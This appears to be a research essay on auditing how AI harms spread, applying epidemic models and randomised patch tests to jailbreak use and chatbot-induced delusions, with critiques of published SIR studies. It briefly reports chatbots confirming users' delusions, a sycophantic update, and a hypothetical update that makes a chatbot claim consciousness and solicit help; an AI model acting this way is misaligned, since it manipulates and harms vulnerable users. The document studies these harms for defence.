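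This is encouraging for an auditor with access to a provider's logs, because earlier attempts at other jailbreaks might predict who will use a new one, much as past sharing predicted future sharing on Facebook. But Eckles and Bakshy warned that their results are less reassuring for rare or new behaviours. For example, a user whose chatbot has just convinced them that it is conscious may have done nothing comparable before. The matched comparison in Tensor Trust is more convincing than most because it followed exact texts, though nobody assigned those texts at random either.

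### Would you jump off a bridge too?

Better matching cannot solve the problem if the similarity that matters is unobserved. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate why with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is falling apart. In an audit, the failing bridge corresponds to a faulty model that both users are exposed to.

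Suppose the researcher can see who is friends with whom and who jumps, but not who enjoys thrills. The argument has three steps:

1. Joey's jump is evidence that he enjoys thrills.
2. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence that Ian enjoys thrills.
3. People who enjoy thrills are more likely to jump, so Joey's jump makes it more likely that Ian will jump later.

Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it. Exactly the same data can arise with or without influence, so a larger sample doesn't help an auditor tell the two cases apart.

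Similarity between friends can make jailbreak use look much more contagious than it is. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users like to test its limits, and each has a 20% chance of using a jailbreak in a given month. The other 90% each have a 1% chance. Users are friends only with people in their own group, and nobody influences anybody. If a user's friend used a jailbreak last month, the user has a 14% chance of using one this month. If the friend didn't, the chance is 2.6%. Having a friend who used a jailbreak therefore seems to make users more than five times as likely to use one. An auditor who knew which users liked to test limits would find no effect of friends within either group.

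Shalizi and Thomas proved that this is a general problem unless researchers observe the traits that link friendship to behaviour, or make strong assumptions about them. The problem also weakens a defence that Hill and colleagues gave for their obesity estimates. They looked at changes in weight after people had become friends, so nobody could have chosen a friend because of those changes. But a shared trait could have brought two people together and then made both gain weight years later. *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) applied standard methods to data on several thousand adolescents and found apparent network effects even in height, which does not spread between friends.

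Another common defence relies on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, whereas a shared trait might seem to affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of them, the named friend still appeared to have more influence than the person who named them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This happened because people tended to name friends whose traits were close to the average.

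*Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) later offered a partial solution. If people form links according to a hidden trait, their positions in the network carry information about that trait. For example, the limit-testers above would form a separate cluster. In a large enough network, adjusting for position can then give an unbiased estimate of influence. The proof assumes that the network stays fixed and that position captures every trait in which friends resemble each other. Jailbreak forums constantly gain and lose members, and providers see only some of the links between their users, so an auditor could rarely rely on this method.

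### Patching some users and watching their contacts

A more direct way to tell the explanations apart is to restrain one of the friends. Shalizi and Thomas point out that restraining Joey will also tend to keep Ian from jumping if there is contagion between them, but not otherwise. Researchers have used the weather as the restraint. Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, studied about 1.1 million runners whose friends often lived elsewhere. Rain in one city keeps runners there at home, and if their friends in a dry city also run less, their own weather cannot be the reason. They found that running is contagious. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain affected what people posted on Facebook and what their friends in other cities posted.

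A provider doesn't have to wait for rain, because it can choose at random which users receive a patch. One version of the test would work as follows:

1. Using records from before the test, the provider works out which users are connected, for example because they share conversations or follow each other.
2. It divides them into clusters with many links inside each cluster and few between clusters.
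3. It chooses half of the clusters at random. In these, it patches a random 80% of users and leaves the other 20% with the old version. In the remaining clusters it patches nobody.
4. It compares new cases among unpatched users in the two kinds of cluster.

Suppose that unpatched users in the clusters without a patch have 100 new cases per 100,000 people on the first day. If patched users immediately stop passing the behaviour on, and users in the same cluster mix at random, the explanations predict these numbers:

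| Cause of the cases | Clusters with no patch | Unpatched users where 80% have the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model or another outside source | 100 | 100 |
| Half outside source, half other users | 100 | 60 |
| Only other users | 100 | 20 |

Dividing the percentage fall by 80% gives the share of cases that other users caused. For example, a fall from 100 cases to 60 is 40%, so other users caused half of the 100. If the behaviour spreads between users, the gap should widen over the following days, because fewer new cases lead to fewer later ones.

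Chance alone decided which clusters received the patch, so homophily cannot explain a systematic difference between the two kinds of cluster. News coverage and detector changes should affect unpatched users in both kinds equally, so they would not explain one either. An ordinary experiment that compared only patched with unpatched users could show that the patch worked, but not whether the behaviour had been spreading. Statisticians call the effect on unpatched contacts an indirect effect, following work by Hudgens and Halloran. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reviews that work.

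Similar tests are already in use. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that Meta has assigned whole clusters of users to different versions of a product, while LinkedIn has used smaller clusters built around individual members. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) simulated an anti-conflict programme among 1,214 students, using data from a real experiment in New Jersey schools. The true effect of treating everyone was 0.27, and the spillover effect from other students was 0.21, so a study that ignored spillover could have missed much of the programme's effect.

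### What would spoil the test

Links between clusters make contagion look weaker than it is, and the more links there are, the weaker it looks. Suppose other users cause every case, but 30% of each user's contacts are in other clusters, half of which have the patch. Unpatched users in patched clusters would then have about 36% as many new cases as users in unpatched clusters, compared with 20% if the clusters had no links. The provider would conclude that other users caused only 80% of the cases.

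Public posts cause a more serious problem. If everyone copies a jailbreak from the same Reddit thread, patching some users hardly changes what the others see. The test would show no difference, and the auditor would attribute the cases to an outside source even though people were copying each other. A fall in cases among unpatched contacts is therefore good evidence of spread within clusters, but no fall is only weak evidence that users don't copy each other. To test for copying from public posts, a platform could hide a random share of them from each user, as Facebook did with shared links. X could have done this with the public requests for Grok to alter people's photos.

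Patched users may also change their contacts' behaviour in other ways. They might ask an unpatched friend to run the jailbreak for them, which would add cases among unpatched users and hide a real fall. Or they might tell friends that the prompt no longer works. Cases would then fall because fewer people tried it, even if the friends had originally found the prompt on their own. Patched users who keep sharing a prompt that has stopped working for them would make contagion look weaker.

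The test also needs many cases. If each group averaged 100 cases and users did not influence each other, chance would produce a difference of 20 or more about one time in six. Because cases tend to cluster, the uncertainty would be greater. A test with so few cases could probably detect a behaviour that spreads mainly between users, but not one where only a tenth of cases are caused by other users.

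Finally, the test leaves some users with a version that the provider knows to be harmful. This might be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces rude jokes, but not for a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a fix has to reach users in stages, the provider could choose the order of the clusters at random and compare those that have the fix with those still waiting. A day-long rollout, like OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, would be long enough to detect a change in the use of a popular jailbreak, but far too short to detect a change in delusions that develop over weeks.

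AI agents are easier to test, at least in a closed environment where their actions can't harm anyone. A provider can reset a random share of agent sessions and check whether unsafe behaviour also falls among the sessions that would have received work from the reset ones. It can also record every message between sessions, so it doesn't have to guess which ones are connected. An experiment like this could have helped explain how so many of OpenAI's agents ended up on the same message board.

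## How well have SIR-type models performed outside medicine?

Researchers can use an SIR-type model to describe a past outbreak, compare possible measures, or forecast what will happen next. Outside medicine, they have mostly used these models to describe past events, often with a good fit, and their best-known forecast was badly wrong.

### The end of Facebook

Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated joining a social network as an infection and leaving it as a recovery. They thought the SIR model described joining well, because people usually join when their friends have. But nobody joins a network expecting to leave after some average time. People lose interest when their friends do, so Cannarella and Spechler made recovery infectious too:

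dR/dt = ν × I × R / N

Here R contains people who have left the network or never wanted to join, and ν is the rate at which contact with them makes users leave. Nobody ever leaves if R starts at zero, but any R above zero can only grow, so every network in the model eventually declines, as the paper acknowledges. Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, extended the model so that any share of users could remain in the long run after the same exponential growth phase. Early growth therefore can't show whether a network will die out.

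Membership data were hard to get, so Cannarella and Spechler used weekly Google searches for each network's name. For MySpace, which had already risen and fallen, their variant had a squared error about 75% lower than plain SIR, but it also had one more number to adjust, the starting size of R. They fitted both models to the whole rise and fall, so the comparison did not test prediction.

Searches for Facebook had only just begun to decline. The best-fitting curve fell to 20% of the peak by about the end of 2014, and the paper concluded that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Curves that fitted almost as well reached 20% as early as July 2014 or as late as February 2016.

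This forecast had a weak basis. The earliest and latest of these curves had nearly identical errors, even though the share of people in R at the start was about one in a billion in the earliest and about four in 10,000 in the latest, roughly 400,000 times as many. The evidence for a decline came from about a year of searches, which followed a sudden 20% jump in October 2012. Cannarella and Spechler removed that jump from the data because they thought a change to Google's search algorithm had caused it.

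Three Facebook data scientists replied by applying the method to Princeton, where the researchers worked. Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* quotes their predictions that the university would have no students by 2021 and, based on searches for "air", that the planet would have no air by 2060. A commenter there objected that Facebook had mocked the paper when it could have answered with evidence.

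Facebook's joke made the serious point that the number of searches for a site does not measure how many people use it. Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014) explains that people used to reach Facebook by typing its name into Google. Once they use an app or a bookmark, searches can fall while visits rise. By the company's count, Facebook grew from about 1.2 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 to more than 2 billion at the end of 2017. An auditor who tracked searches for a jailbreak could likewise mistake a fall in searches for a fall in use, since people who have saved the prompt no longer need to look for it.

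### Sceptics on Twitter

Jin, Dougherty and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemiological Modeling of News and Rumors on Twitter*, chose a model called SEIZ for eight stories, four true and four false. They rejected plain SIR because they saw no obvious meaning for "recovering" from a piece of news. In their version, infected people (I) have tweeted about the story, exposed people (E) have heard it and will tweet later, and sceptics (Z) have heard it but don't tweet:

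dS/dt = −β × S × I/N − b × S × Z/N

dE/dt = (1 − p) × β × S × I/N + (1 − l) × b × S × Z/N − ρ × E × I/N − ε × E

dI/dt = p × β × S × I/N + ρ × E × I/N + ε × E

dZ/dt = l × b × S × Z/N

A susceptible person who meets an infected person tweets at once with probability p and otherwise becomes exposed. A susceptible person who meets a sceptic becomes a sceptic with probability l and otherwise becomes exposed. Exposed people start tweeting at rate ρ through further contact with infected people, or at rate ε on their own.

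SEIZ had an average relative error of 0.045, compared with 0.069 for SIS, a simpler model in which people move only between susceptible and infected. Most of the improvement came from the true stories, where the average error fell from 0.061 with SIS to 0.026 with SEIZ. For the rumours it fell only from 0.077 to 0.064, and SIS did slightly better on the rumour that the world would end in December 2012.

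SEIZ also has more parameters to fit, with six rates and probabilities and four unknown starting sizes, while SIS has two rates and two starting sizes. Jin and colleagues measured the errors on the same tweets they had used for fitting, so some of SEIZ's advantage may reflect its extra parameters. They did not know how many people could have seen each story, so they estimated the population size as part of the fit too.

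Exposed users and sceptics are also hard to tell apart. *CD-SEIZ* (2020), a later extension of the model, defines exposed users as people who have seen a tweet and will respond after a delay, and sceptics as people who have seen it and chosen to ignore it. Until the exposed users respond, both groups have seen the tweet and done nothing. An auditor would have to infer the size of each group from the number of people who responded over time.

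The fit for the Boston Marathon bombing was one of the best, but it gave very little weight to contagion. Susceptible people became sceptics at an effective rate about 310,000 times the rate at which contact with tweeters made them tweet at once. Most of those who did tweet first entered the exposed group and then started tweeting mainly on their own. Jin and colleagues concluded that media outside Twitter were the main driver of the tweets. Their epidemic model could fit tweets driven by a common source because it let exposed people start tweeting without being prompted by other tweeters.

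They also tried to use the fitted values to separate news from rumours. They divided the rates of entry into the exposed group by the rates of exit from it, and got high values for three of the true stories and low values for all four rumours. The fourth true story, Michelle Obama's appearance at the Oscars, also had a low value, which they suggested was because she appeared by video link. The ratio might be useful, but eight stories are too few to tell, and they had no second set to test it on.

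### Two reproduction numbers for the same posts

Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, estimated R0 for discussion of COVID-19 on five platforms between January 1 and February 14, 2020. A new case was a user who began to post about the subject, whether or not the post was true. They fitted an SIR model to the total number of such users, and compared it with a growth formula that makes no assumptions about how people influence each other:

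number of authors = (R0 / (1 + d)^t)^t

Here t is the number of days and d slows the growth over time. The table shows the 5–95% range for each estimate.

| Platform | R0 from the growth formula | R0 from SIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 |

The R0 ranges from the growth formula and the SIR model do not overlap on any platform. One reason is that R0 in the growth formula is a daily growth factor, which equals the number of new posters per existing poster only if each generation of posters lasts a day. The two models rank the platforms in much the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than the values. Cinelli and colleagues call the SIR estimate for Instagram unrealistic because the number of people posting there jumped too abruptly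 for a standard epidemic model.

"The COVID-19 social media infodemic" interpreted an R0 above 1 as a sign that an "infodemic" was possible. But R0 can also exceed 1 when people respond to a common source. Activity on all five platforms changed around January 20, when the World Health Organization issued its first situation report on the virus, and many people probably started posting because they had seen the news, not because another user had posted. The Twitter estimate also rests on only 19 days of data, which began on January 27.

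The findings on misinformation came from comparing counts of posts and reactions, not from the SIR model. Posts linking to questionable news outlets grew in proportion to those linking to reliable ones, so the shape of the curve did not distinguish them, but the number of reactions did. On Gab, a lightly moderated network with a largely far-right user base, questionable posts received an average of 5.6 reactions and reliable ones 1.4. On YouTube, questionable posts received about a third as many reactions as reliable ones. An auditor could make this kind of comparison without estimating a contact rate.

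### Adding persuasion to the contact rate

*Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2026) lets β vary with how positive the posts' language was, how many likes and shares they received, and how long they were. These features are based on a psychological theory in which people respond either to quick cues, such as emotion and popularity, or to the argument itself. Length represents the effort of processing the argument.

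The main dataset contained about 360,000 tweets about COVID-19 misinformation from March to July 2020. Adding the three features reduced the typical error from 906 to 856, or 5.5%. This is a small gain for three extra coefficients, and Sikosana and colleagues measured it on the same data they used to fit the model. Adding the features also moved the model's peak from day 150 to day 160. March to July has only 153 days, so if day 1 was in March, the new peak came after the data ended.

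Sikosana and colleagues criticise plain SIR for predicting "near-universal exposure" when R0 is above 1. But an R0 only slightly above 1 leaves most people uninfected, and their own baseline model is a counterexample. It has three groups for a disease and three for misinformation, with no term connecting the two sets, so the misinformation half is an ordinary SIR model with renamed groups. Its fitted rates of β = 0.204 and γ = 0.139 give an R0 of 1.47. By the final-size equation, an outbreak with that R0 reaches 56% of people, and their simulation ends with the same share recovered and 44% still susceptible. They present the 44% as support for their model over SIR, although SIR predicts it.

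The coefficients are also hard to interpret. An increase of one standard deviation in word count supposedly lowers β by about 64, which makes no sense for a rate near 0.2 unless there was further rescaling. More likes and shares also appear to slow the spread. Sikosana and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, and list checks that could test whether it is stable, but did not run them.

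On another dataset, of news rumours, the model produced a sharp peak at 38% of users around day 45. On a further dataset, of health discussions, the three features barely changed over time, so β was almost constant and the persuasion theory added little. A provider considering this approach should first check whether its own signals vary enough over time to change β meaningfully.

### AI-generated text in training data

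When AI models train on text written by earlier models, their output can become worse and less varied, which researchers call model collapse. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* uses SIR equations for two linked populations, collections of training text (D) and AI models (M). Contaminated models add AI-generated text to the collections at a rate β_D, and contaminated collections affect the models trained on them at a rate β_M. Filtering and retraining produce recoveries at rates γ_D and γ_M. Old collections and models go out of use at rates μ_D and μ_M. The reproduction number is

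R0 = √(β_D × β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D) × (γ_M + μ_M)))

The formula takes a square root because contamination completes a cycle in two steps, from text to model and back to text. With the baseline monthly rates, the fraction is (0.216 × 0.340) / (0.119 × 0.090), so one full cycle multiplies contamination by about 6.9. The average step multiplies it by the square root of that, 2.62, which is the paper's baseline R0. R0 is 1.10 in an optimistic scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one.

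Of the rates in the formula, only β_D was estimated from a trend over time, using six figures for the share of web text that AI had written:

| Date | Share of web text |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5% |
| June 2023 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 20% |
| May 2024 | 37% |
| January 2025 | 55% |
| April 2025 | 74% |

The last figure is a projection from earlier data. The paper fits exponential growth to all six figures, which would take the share past 100% within a few months of the last one. It then adds the assumed γ_D and μ_D to the monthly growth rate of about 0.098 to get a β_D of 0.217, so more than half of this estimate comes from assumed values.

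The range of R0 also depends mostly on assumptions. Across the three scenarios, β_D varies only from 0.201 to 0.231, which would change R0 only from 2.53 to 2.71 if the other rates stayed at their baseline values. The scenarios are not entirely consistent, because the optimistic one doubles γ_D and slightly lowers β_D. If contamination grew at the observed rate despite faster removal, β_D must have been higher. Recalculating β_D for each scenario with the paper's formula would give an R0 of about 1.4 in the optimistic scenario and 5.1 in the pessimistic one.

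The author, Xiangyu Wang, calls the calibration illustrative and says it does not measure the real R0. Wang also reports experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Over seven generations, each trained only on the previous one's output, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 33.5 to 126.9. When half of the training text was real, perplexity rose only to 35.9. These results show that the share of AI text in the training data affects how much the model degrades, but many theories would predict that, and Wang did not fit the SIR equations to the results.

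One experiment tested an idea more specific to the two-layer model, that training on text from several AI models does less damage than training on text from one. When all the training text was synthetic, perplexity rose by 85.6 with five models and 87.6 with one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When half the text was real, the experiment detected no difference. Even a clear result would have only weakly supported the equations, because Wang had added this idea as a separate assumption.

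The model could still help compare measures. Wang found that R0 was most sensitive to γ_D, the rate at which people detect and remove AI text, and recommended filtering. This ranking partly reflects the ranges Wang chose, since γ_D could vary more than twelvefold and β_D only sevenfold. In the formula for R0, halving β_D has the same effect as doubling γ_D + μ_D.

### Forecasts of a real epidemic

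Even for a disease, where people really do infect each other, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that no one can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point while it is still growing. They added a group for people in lockdown to the SIR model and fitted it to Spanish data up to March 29, 2020. The model fitted the data well but gave only a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. In the other 74% of cases, growth slowed and then continued at a lower exponential rate.

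Continued growth and decline both begin with the same bend in the curve, and small differences in the growth rate become large over time. Suppose 20,000 people are infected and the data can't distinguish growth of 1% a day from a decline of 1% a day. The two possibilities are about 21,500 and 18,600 cases after a week, but about 36,000 and 11,000 after 60 days.

Spain's epidemic peaked around April 18, but this does not prove the forecast wrong, because the government had closed all non-essential businesses on March 30. Even after the peak, the forecast dates for confirmed cases falling below 1,000 spanned about three months. When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to error-free data generated by the same model, the range of possible futures was still wide. Better records would therefore help an AI provider, but would not let it predict the day misuse will peak.

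In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, which many teams had made one to four weeks ahead. The teams used many kinds of model, so the results reflect epidemic forecasting in general and not only SIR. The baseline assumed that the latest week's count would continue. Only seven of 22 teams beat it for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole.

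The forecasts were worst during surges, when people most needed them. A 95% prediction interval should contain the true count 95% of the time, but that share fell below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. Combining the teams' forecasts helped, and the combined forecast did at least as well as the baseline in every state, but it also failed during the surges.

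Forecasts of deaths were more successful. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models and found that a combined forecast was more accurate than any of its component models. Deaths follow infections by weeks, so forecasters could use cases that had already occurred. Similarly, a provider already knows who talked to a faulty version of its chatbot, so it could probably forecast late reports of harm from that version better than new uses of a jailbreak.

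This record supports using SIR-type models to describe past outbreaks, but a good fit doesn't prove contagion, because a model whose transmission rate β can change freely will fit almost any curve. The record supports forecasts only a few weeks ahead, preferably from several models, and even those can fail in a surge. Comparisons of possible measures are harder to judge because only one of the scenarios happens. Sikosana and colleagues suggest, based on a simulation rather than a trial, that intervening within two days of a surge in emotional posts could cut exposure by a third.

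Castro and colleagues still consider SIR-type models useful for estimating how likely different outcomes are under specific measures. Comparing measures this way can be more reliable than forecasting. Suppose 1,000 users in a service of 1,000,000 have a jailbreak, γ is 0.1, and β is between 0.25 and 0.35. If the provider halves β, about 1,400 to 2,900 users will be infected after two weeks. If it instead raises γ to 0.15 by finding misuse sooner, about 4,000 to 16,000 will be. Halving β is better across the whole range, even though neither total is precise. But if a faulty AI model were causing every case, only raising γ would help, eventually reducing the infected group by a third.

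## What data and steps would an audit need?

AI companies already publish a few figures on how often their users seem to be in trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap.

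In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) converted the first two estimates into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. They still relied on these 2025 figures in August 2026 and noted that nobody outside the company had validated them.

Small detection errors matter a great deal for events this rare. Suppose that 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds all of them but also flags 0.05% of the other users. It would flag about 0.07% of users in total, and about 70% of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, but it does not give error rates in its announcement.

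OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The estimate is about what the model wrote, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. We can't convert it into a number of users without knowing the rate before the update.

### 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot might disempower a user: distorting the user's picture of reality, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, and taking over decisions that depend on the user's values.

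One AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user had malicious intentions, so the study covers the manipulation case but not misuse. A stronger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a delusional belief, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

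The researchers separated this potential from actual harm, much as an audit would separate exposure from infection. They counted actual harm only if the conversation contained a sign of it, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found actual distortion of reality in 0.048% of conversations and actual distortion of actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since users who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

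The ratings also contain errors. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels. If the model rates a conversation "moderate" and a human rates it "severe", the ratings are within one level, but the conversation is left out of the severe total. The first filter also removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. But this finding comes from conversations on which users submitted feedback, and the kind of user who submits feedback may have changed. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If relationship conversations rose from 5% to 10% of the feedback, and all other conversations had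 a rate of 1%, the overall rate would rise from 1.35% to 1.7% even if Claude had not changed. Sharma and colleagues noted that the increase coincided with the release of two new models but did not attribute it to them.

### Why these percentages don't give a contact rate

OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users in a week and Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If each conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of a severe problem, someone who had 20 conversations a week would have a 1.5% chance of at least one that week. But the same few people probably account for many of the cases, so the share of users affected could be much lower.

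Neither figure shows how many cases are new. In a steady outbreak, the number of people affected at one time equals the number of new cases a day multiplied by the average duration in days. If we treat OpenAI's 560,000 as the number affected at one time, an average duration of ten days implies 56,000 new cases a day. An average of 173 days, the duration implied by the reports to the Human Line Project, gives about 3,200. If the outbreak isn't steady, knowing the average duration isn't enough to calculate the number of new cases, because most of the 560,000 could have fallen ill months earlier.

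A weekly percentage also doesn't show whether users were already unwell, were made ill by the chatbot, or took up a belief that another user had posted. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the OpenAI figure doesn't even distinguish delusions associated with AI from psychosis in general.

### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. It is meant for a single incident, such as a faulty update or a popular jailbreak, and would work as follows:

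1. Define a case in writing before looking at the counts, including when it begins and ends.
2. Count the active users every day, and how many of them the harmful behaviour reached.
3. Have people check a sample of conversations every week, to measure how many cases the detector misses and how many it flags wrongly.
4. Follow a random sample of affected users over time, including those who leave the service, to estimate the recovery rate γ.
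5. Record every change to the model, its system prompt, the detector and the product, with the date and the share of users who received it.
6. Fit three models to the case counts: one with only an outside source, one with only spread between users, and one with both.
7. Test the three models on weeks left out of the fit.
8. Report a range for each result that covers every model and every value of γ the data cannot rule out.

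For harm to mental health, the definition may be the hardest part. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that criteria agreed by clinicians would help researchers and regulators track cases, much as drug regulators track side effects. They also warn that it may be too early to recognise a new illness from anecdotes. An audit can avoid the question of whether this is a new illness, because it only needs criteria that different raters apply in the same way, though even that is difficult to achieve. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a chatbot's response was desirable, which is probably easier to judge than whether a user is deluded.

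An audit would need to estimate how many affected users the detector misses, which would take a very large random sample. If 0.1% of users are affected and the detector finds 70% of them, reviewers who read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would find only about three missed cases, too few to estimate the miss rate reliably. They could instead read many conversations that the detector scored just below its cut-off and fewer of the rest, then weight the results to reflect the whole population. They would need to repeat this whenever users reword a jailbreak.

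The table lists the data that each quantity needs.

| Quantity | Data needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Active users (N) and susceptible users (S) | daily active accounts; for a jailbreak, also earlier requests that the model refused | provider |
| New cases | dated detections that meet the case definition | provider |
| Ascertainment | flagged and unflagged conversations that people have checked | provider |
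| Recovery rate (γ) | repeated interviews with affected users, including former users | the users themselves |
| Outside source (a) | number of users on each version every day; dates of announcements and news coverage | provider, news archives |
| Contact rate (β) | records of who saw whose prompt, or a randomised patch test | forums and messaging apps, or provider |

### An invented incident

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users. An update causes it to tell some of them that it is conscious and needs their help, and a few users post the prompts that led it to say this. The provider gives the update to a tenth of its users in the first week, half in the second and everyone from the third, then withdraws it after the sixth. The case definition requires a user to have acted on the belief that the chatbot is conscious and needs help, for example by sending money to a campaign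 to free it. Follow-up interviews suggest that a quarter of affected users recover each week.

Since nearly everyone is still susceptible, the combined model can leave out S/N:

new cases = a × (users with the update) + β × (users infected at the end of the previous week)

The model with only an outside source has β = 0, and the model with only spread has a = 0. The auditor fits all three models to the first six weeks and uses them to predict the next two. The last three columns show the number of new cases under each model.

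| Week | Users with the update | Actual new cases | Outside source only | Spread only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20 | 28 | (given) | 20 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 104 | 138 | 12 | 104 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 224 | 276 | 71 | 224 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 263 | 276 | 187 | 263 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 276 | 297 | 300 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 335 | 276 | 402 | 335 |
| 7 | 0 | 168 | 0 | 502 | 168 |
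| 8 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 676 | 160 |

The combined model was certain to do best, because the invented counts come from an outbreak with both causes, with an a of 0.0002 and a β of 0.2 per week. Real counts would never match so closely. The example still shows why the last two weeks are so useful. If β could change every week, the spread-only model would fit weeks 2 to 6 exactly, but with its last β carried forward it would predict 418 cases in week 7, two and a half times the actual number.

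To test the model with only an outside source more fairly, the auditor should add a plausible delay to it, because a belief may take weeks to develop and cases could appear after the withdrawal even if no user had influenced another. The auditor should also leave more than two weeks of data out of the fit, because delayed cases eventually run out, while cases in the combined model would take about 13 weeks to halve.

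By the end of week 6, the update had directly caused 920 of the 1,246 cases, and other users had caused the remaining 326 (26%). Each infected user leads to an average of 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 more cases, so the outbreak will end by itself, but slowly. If nothing else changes, there will be about 3,400 further cases after the withdrawal, nearly three times as many as before it, so a provider that closed the incident on the day of the withdrawal would miss most of the harm.

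That forecast depends heavily on the recovery rate. Suppose the auditor had estimated from the interviews that 15% of affected users recover each week instead of 25%. Refitting the combined model would give a β of 0.175 and a reproduction number of 1.17, so the outbreak would keep growing after the withdrawal. The predicted case counts for weeks 7 and 8 would be 172 and 176, close enough to the actual 168 and 160 that chance could explain the difference. The estimated share of the first six weeks' cases that came from other users would still be 25%. The auditor could report that share with some confidence, but would have to say that the data don't show whether the outbreak is ending.

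Interviewing more affected users would show which recovery rate is right sooner than collecting more case counts would. If a quarter of affected users recovered each week, about 32% would still be affected after four weeks, compared with 52% if about 15% recovered each week. Among 100 interviewed users, that is a difference of about 20 people, which chance would rarely produce.

### People who stop answering

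The interviews lose much of their value if people drop out. Suppose only 60 of the 100 users can still be reached after four weeks, and 19 of them are still ill. If the other 40 have all recovered, 19% of the original group are still ill. If none of them has, the figure is 59%. Both recovery rates would give a figure within that range.

People may leave because they feel better and want nothing more to do with the chatbot, or because they are too unwell to reply. They are harder to find once their accounts are closed. An invitation from the provider saying that its software has flagged someone as possibly deluded could frighten that person or confirm a belief that they are being watched. It might be better for a clinic or support group to conduct the interviews.

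A time-to-recovery curve, known in medical research as a Kaplan–Meier curve, includes data from people who drop out, up to the point when they leave. If 20 of 100 affected users recover in the first week, 80% are still affected. If another 20 then stop responding and 15 of the remaining 60 recover in the second week, 75% of that group are still affected. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate that 60% of users are still affected after two weeks. Counting everyone who left as recovered would give 45%. The method assumes that people who leave recover at the same pace as those who stay, so the auditor should also publish the results for the best and worst cases, in which everyone who left recovered or no one did.

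### What simpler tools can answer

Using the curve requires no assumption about how people became ill, so it would work equally well for a jailbreak that users copy and for a faulty update. It can also show whether users recover faster after a provider changes how its chatbot responds.

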